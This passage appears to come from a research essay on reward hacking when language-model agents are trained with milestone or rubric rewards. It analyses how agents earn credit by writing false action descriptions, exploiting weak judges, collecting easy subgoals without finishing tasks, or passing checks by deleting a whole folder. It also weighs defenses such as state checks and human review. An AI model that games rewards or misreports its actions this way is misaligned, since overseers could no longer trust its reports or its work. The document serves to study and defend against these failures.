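If the agent does write the action descriptions, it can earn a milestone by writing "tap the delete button" while tapping something else. The policy update would also cover the words of the description, so it would directly reinforce the false sentence. In a milder version, the descriptions stay true but their wording drifts towards that of the milestones. Because the reward for a hit is the similarity score, this can raise a hit from 0.8 to nearly 1 without changing the agent's actions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a similar weakness in rubrics, where a model can learn to write that it has ensured safety without doing so.

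Zheng and colleagues don't report how often false hits occurred during training. Their agents completed more tasks than agents trained with outcome reward, so false hits can't have dominated, but a moderate number wouldn't show up in the results.

### How a weak detector fails during training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model is trained against a weak detector. They used GRPO and fixed rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. One version learned from scores given by GPT-4o-mini, and the other from scores given by GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge. A panel of three frontier models from different companies also scored the answers, but its scores were not used in training.

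Every 25 iterations, the researchers took 300 test questions and looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
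| New credits the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the rejected share could partly be an artefact. Some criteria switch from unmet to met between checks only because the model words its answer differently, and a weak judge gets many of these wrong. Real gains outnumber these accidental switches while the model is improving, but once it stops, most of the switches left are accidental, so the rejected share rises even if the model has learned no new way to exploit the judge.

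Two other results are harder to explain this way. First, GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Second, on HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model was still improving at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but the rejected share rose by a similar amount with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

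GPT-4o-mini's 82.9% accuracy is close to that of ADMIRE's matcher, but the exploitation rates don't apply to ADMIRE, because matching a short action to one expected milestone is a different task. In both cases, however, accuracy measured before training is a poor guide to accuracy afterwards. Testing ADMIRE's matcher on 500 pairs doesn't measure how it would perform on descriptions from an agent that has learned what the matcher accepts.

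The errors fell into three groups of similar size: the judge credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted statements that were on topic but too imprecise. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment that plants known biases in a judge, so that they could identify when exploitation begins.

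### Real milestones, unfinished tasks

Even with an accurate detector, an agent can collect milestones without finishing the task. The circling bicycle is the classic case, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes another, in which a boat-racing agent circled a small area to collect the same items repeatedly and never finished the race. Rewarding each milestone only once prevents such loops, but an agent can still collect the easy milestones and stop.

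*LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) shows that models can meet subgoals much more often than they complete tasks. The benchmark has 36 tasks in the video game *League of Legends*, with 82 subgoals that a program checks against the game's data. Three models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, made 324 attempts in total. In tasks about developing a character, they met 55.5% of subgoals but completed 23.5% of tasks. In tasks about maintaining health, mana or survival, they met 27.0% of subgoals and completed no tasks.

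Yu evaluated existing models and didn't train any on these subgoals, so the gap isn't evidence of exploitation. Multiplying the success rates of the individual subgoals explains most of it. The development tasks have about three subgoals each, and an agent that met each one independently 55.5% of the time would complete 17% of such tasks. In the survival tasks, the same calculation predicts about two successes in 63 attempts, which is close to zero.

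The agents passed 85.2% of checks for subgoals that preserve a condition, such as staying alive, but only 25.4% of checks for subgoals that achieve something, such as reaching a level. An agent can pass many preservation checks by doing nothing. In one task, the character must kill at least 20 minor enemies, keep at least 80% of its health, and be alive at the end, so an agent that never leaves its base meets two of the three requirements.

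Training on those subgoals could make this worse. Suppose the agent stays at the base in seven of eight rollouts and meets two subgoals each time. In the eighth, it goes out to fight, makes ten kills and is dead at the end, so it meets none. With equal rewards per subgoal, GRPO gives each of the first seven rollouts an advantage of +0.38 and gives the eighth, the only one in which the agent attempted the task, −2.65. These advantages are calculated, not observed in training, but they suggest rewarding preserved conditions only when the agent also achieves something.

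*SpecBench* (2026) found a related gap in programming, where agents can pass checks on individual features without making those features work together. The gap grew with task size.

For rubrics, the equivalent is an answer that meets the criteria but is worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while judges from the same panel who had no rubric preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% went to correctness or avoiding faults. This imbalance is a plausible cause of the declines, although the researchers didn't test it by changing the weights.

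### When a bad success becomes the standard

ADMIRE generates its milestones from rollouts that passed the final check, so a rollout that passed by luck or by cheating can affect the rewards for every later attempt.

A lucky success might include a detour, such as opening the note's information page before deleting it. With only one rollout to work from, GPT-4o may wrongly make the detour a required milestone. It can remove that milestone after a later, shorter success, but until then, an agent that skips the detour gets no credit for that milestone or any later one.

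A dishonest success is harder to remove because cheating often takes fewer steps. Suppose the final check tests only whether the note is gone, and the agent learns to delete the whole folder. GPT-4o's instructions describe the rollout as successfully completed and don't tell it to check whether the method was legitimate. GPT-4o could then mistake deleting the folder for the kind of improvement the instructions call for.

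In a hypothetical group of eight rollouts, four delete the folder in four steps each, and four delete only the note in ten steps each. All eight pass the final check.

| Reward | Advantage of steps that hit a milestone | Advantage of all other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | – | 0 |
| Old list, with four milestones on the honest route | +1.6 (honest rollouts) | −0.6 |
| Revised list, with two milestones on the folder route | +2.4 (dishonest rollouts) | −0.4 |

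Revising the list shifts the higher reward from the honest route to the cheat. These figures assume that all hits have the same similarity, and a smaller milestone weight wouldn't change them. The example also assumes that GPT-4o adopts the folder route, though it might refuse to after seeing the screenshots. Zheng and colleagues don't report such a case.

The agent may also influence the wording of its milestones. GPT-4o writes them partly from the action descriptions, with instructions to keep important keywords unchanged. If the agent writes those descriptions, its own phrases can end up in the milestones and make its later descriptions match them more easily.

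Shan and Shao warn that updating the criteria and the policy together risks feedback loops, criteria that drift from their purpose, and dependence on the evaluator. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a different method from EvoRubrics, provides some of the closest evidence on these risks. Its model writes both the answers and the new criteria, and a frozen copy of the starting model rejects invalid criteria. At the end of training, three annotators audited the criteria for 20 medical questions and judged 5.1% invalid with this check and 39.1% without it.

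Without the check, an 8-billion-parameter model still improved from 34.2 to 43.1 on HealthBench, which supplied its training questions. But it fell from 49.3 to 47.8 on a second medical benchmark, where the full method reached 53.8. A revision process can therefore accumulate bad criteria while results on questions similar to the training data still look good. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's answers made the criteria worse or whether the model wrote poor criteria because it lacked supervision.

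### Does a dominant outcome reward prevent this?

Milestones may do harm even if success always earns more than failure. ADMIRE's starting weight meets this condition, but GRPO compares rollouts only within a group. Suppose that in a group of eight, one ten-step rollout fails the task but earns false hits on all four milestones, each with a similarity of 0.8. Some of the other seven complete the task with real hits on the same four milestones, and the rest fail without hitting any.

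| Successful rollouts in the group | Advantage of the cheating rollout's ordinary steps | Advantage of its false hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.2 | +3.2 |
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

(These figures use the starting weight and count k over the whole rollout.) A dominant outcome reward discourages false hits once the agent often succeeds, but not in groups where every rollout fails.

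Giving the outcome more weight also doesn't prevent dishonest successes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that rewarding only the final state leaves the steps in between unconstrained, so agents can find shortcuts, which the extra weight then reinforces.

### Checking the state of the environment

A stronger defense against false descriptions is to ignore them and check the phone itself. If a program checks whether the notes app is open, the agent cannot earn that milestone with a false description. LOLPlay and BEACON both check milestones this way.

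Programs have loopholes too. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) cites a finding that over 15% of tasks in five benchmarks for command-line agents had checks that an agent could cheat. Reinforcement learning may also make agents more likely to look for such loopholes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models on identical tasks and found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, cheated substantially more than DeepSeek-V3. Even a perfect state check would reward the game character for staying at its base.

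### Testing a revision before adopting it

A designer can score stored rollouts under both the old milestone list and the proposed one. ADMIRE's matcher was measured at about 45 comparisons a second, so a hundred 20-step rollouts would take less than a minute.

In the folder example, the test would show honest successes dropping from four hits to none. But older successes would also lose hits after a legitimate change from scrolling to searching. Rescoring therefore shows that the list now rewards a different route, but not whether that route is acceptable. A rule that rejected every such change would block the revisions ADMIRE is designed to make. The test is more useful if the stored set includes known cheats, since no revision should raise their scores, though it would still miss new ones.

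Shan and Shao propose a similar test for judges. They would score a fixed set of answers repeatedly and measure drift in each criterion as

$$\text{Drift}(c, t) = 1 - \text{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

where $s_0$ and $s_t$ are the scores at the start and at iteration t. A large drift would trigger new criteria or a human audit. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated this.

### Measures that never enter training

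An independent measure can reveal exploitation that doesn't show in the training reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so with the weak judge it couldn't be used to decide when to stop training, but the panel's score could. Similarly, in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family scores unfamiliar test cases every 20 steps.

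Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. In all four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's peak. A designer can use this signal to detect when learning has stalled, but not to judge whether the rubric is any good.

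A measure that resembles the training reward can share its faults. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench, although judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. Like the training reward, HealthBench scores answers against written criteria, and about three quarters of the weight is on criteria that reward including something. For the phone agent, a useful independent measure would be whether the other notes are still there. But if the designer uses that measure to choose between revisions, it starts to influence training, and the designer needs a new one.

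### What human reviewers can catch

Milestones are short sentences, so a person can review a change in seconds. A reviewer would probably object to "delete the folder" in a list of milestones for deleting one note. The EvoRubric audit shows that people can also find factual errors and duplicates among criteria.

In the existing review of ADMIRE's lists, raters checked only whether the screen elements existed, the order made sense, and the steps were suitably detailed. Their scale didn't cover how an agent could earn a milestone dishonestly, or whether the rollout behind it had cheated. They also reviewed the lists only after training, when a bad milestone would already have had its effect. A reviewer who sees only the text of a list can't detect false action descriptions, so the review should include the screenshots for some of the hits.

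Reviewing every change may be impractical when a method makes thousands, as RARE does. A designer could review only the changes that affect which stored rollouts score best, plus a random sample of the rest.

### When revision closes a loophole

Revision helps most when the fault is visible in the outputs and the model or person revising has some reason to call it a fault. DR Tulu's added penalty for copying source text is an example. The rubrics in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues gave little weight to errors and padding, so adding penalties for these would be a natural fix. Splitting criteria could also help. In about a third of the judge's errors, a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. Two separate criteria would make that mistake less likely.

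It also matters when the criteria are revised. RARE replaces a criterion only when every script gets full marks, so a loophole that half the scripts use can remain until all of them use it. A designer could act sooner, at least on tasks with a final check, by watching for milestone hits that rise while the success rate stays flat. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, but these repairs can't cover every behaviour that training will produce. Rubric Dropout leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step, so the rubric keeps changing as the model trains.

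Revising the milestone list can't fix a detector that accepts false descriptions, and it can make the problem worse if the new milestones come from rollouts that exploited the old reward. Mahmoud and colleagues kept their rubrics fixed and suggest updating them online as a next step. ADMIRE's comparison of fixed and revised lists measured task success but not false hits or dishonest successes, so it doesn't show whether revision reduced or increased exploitation.
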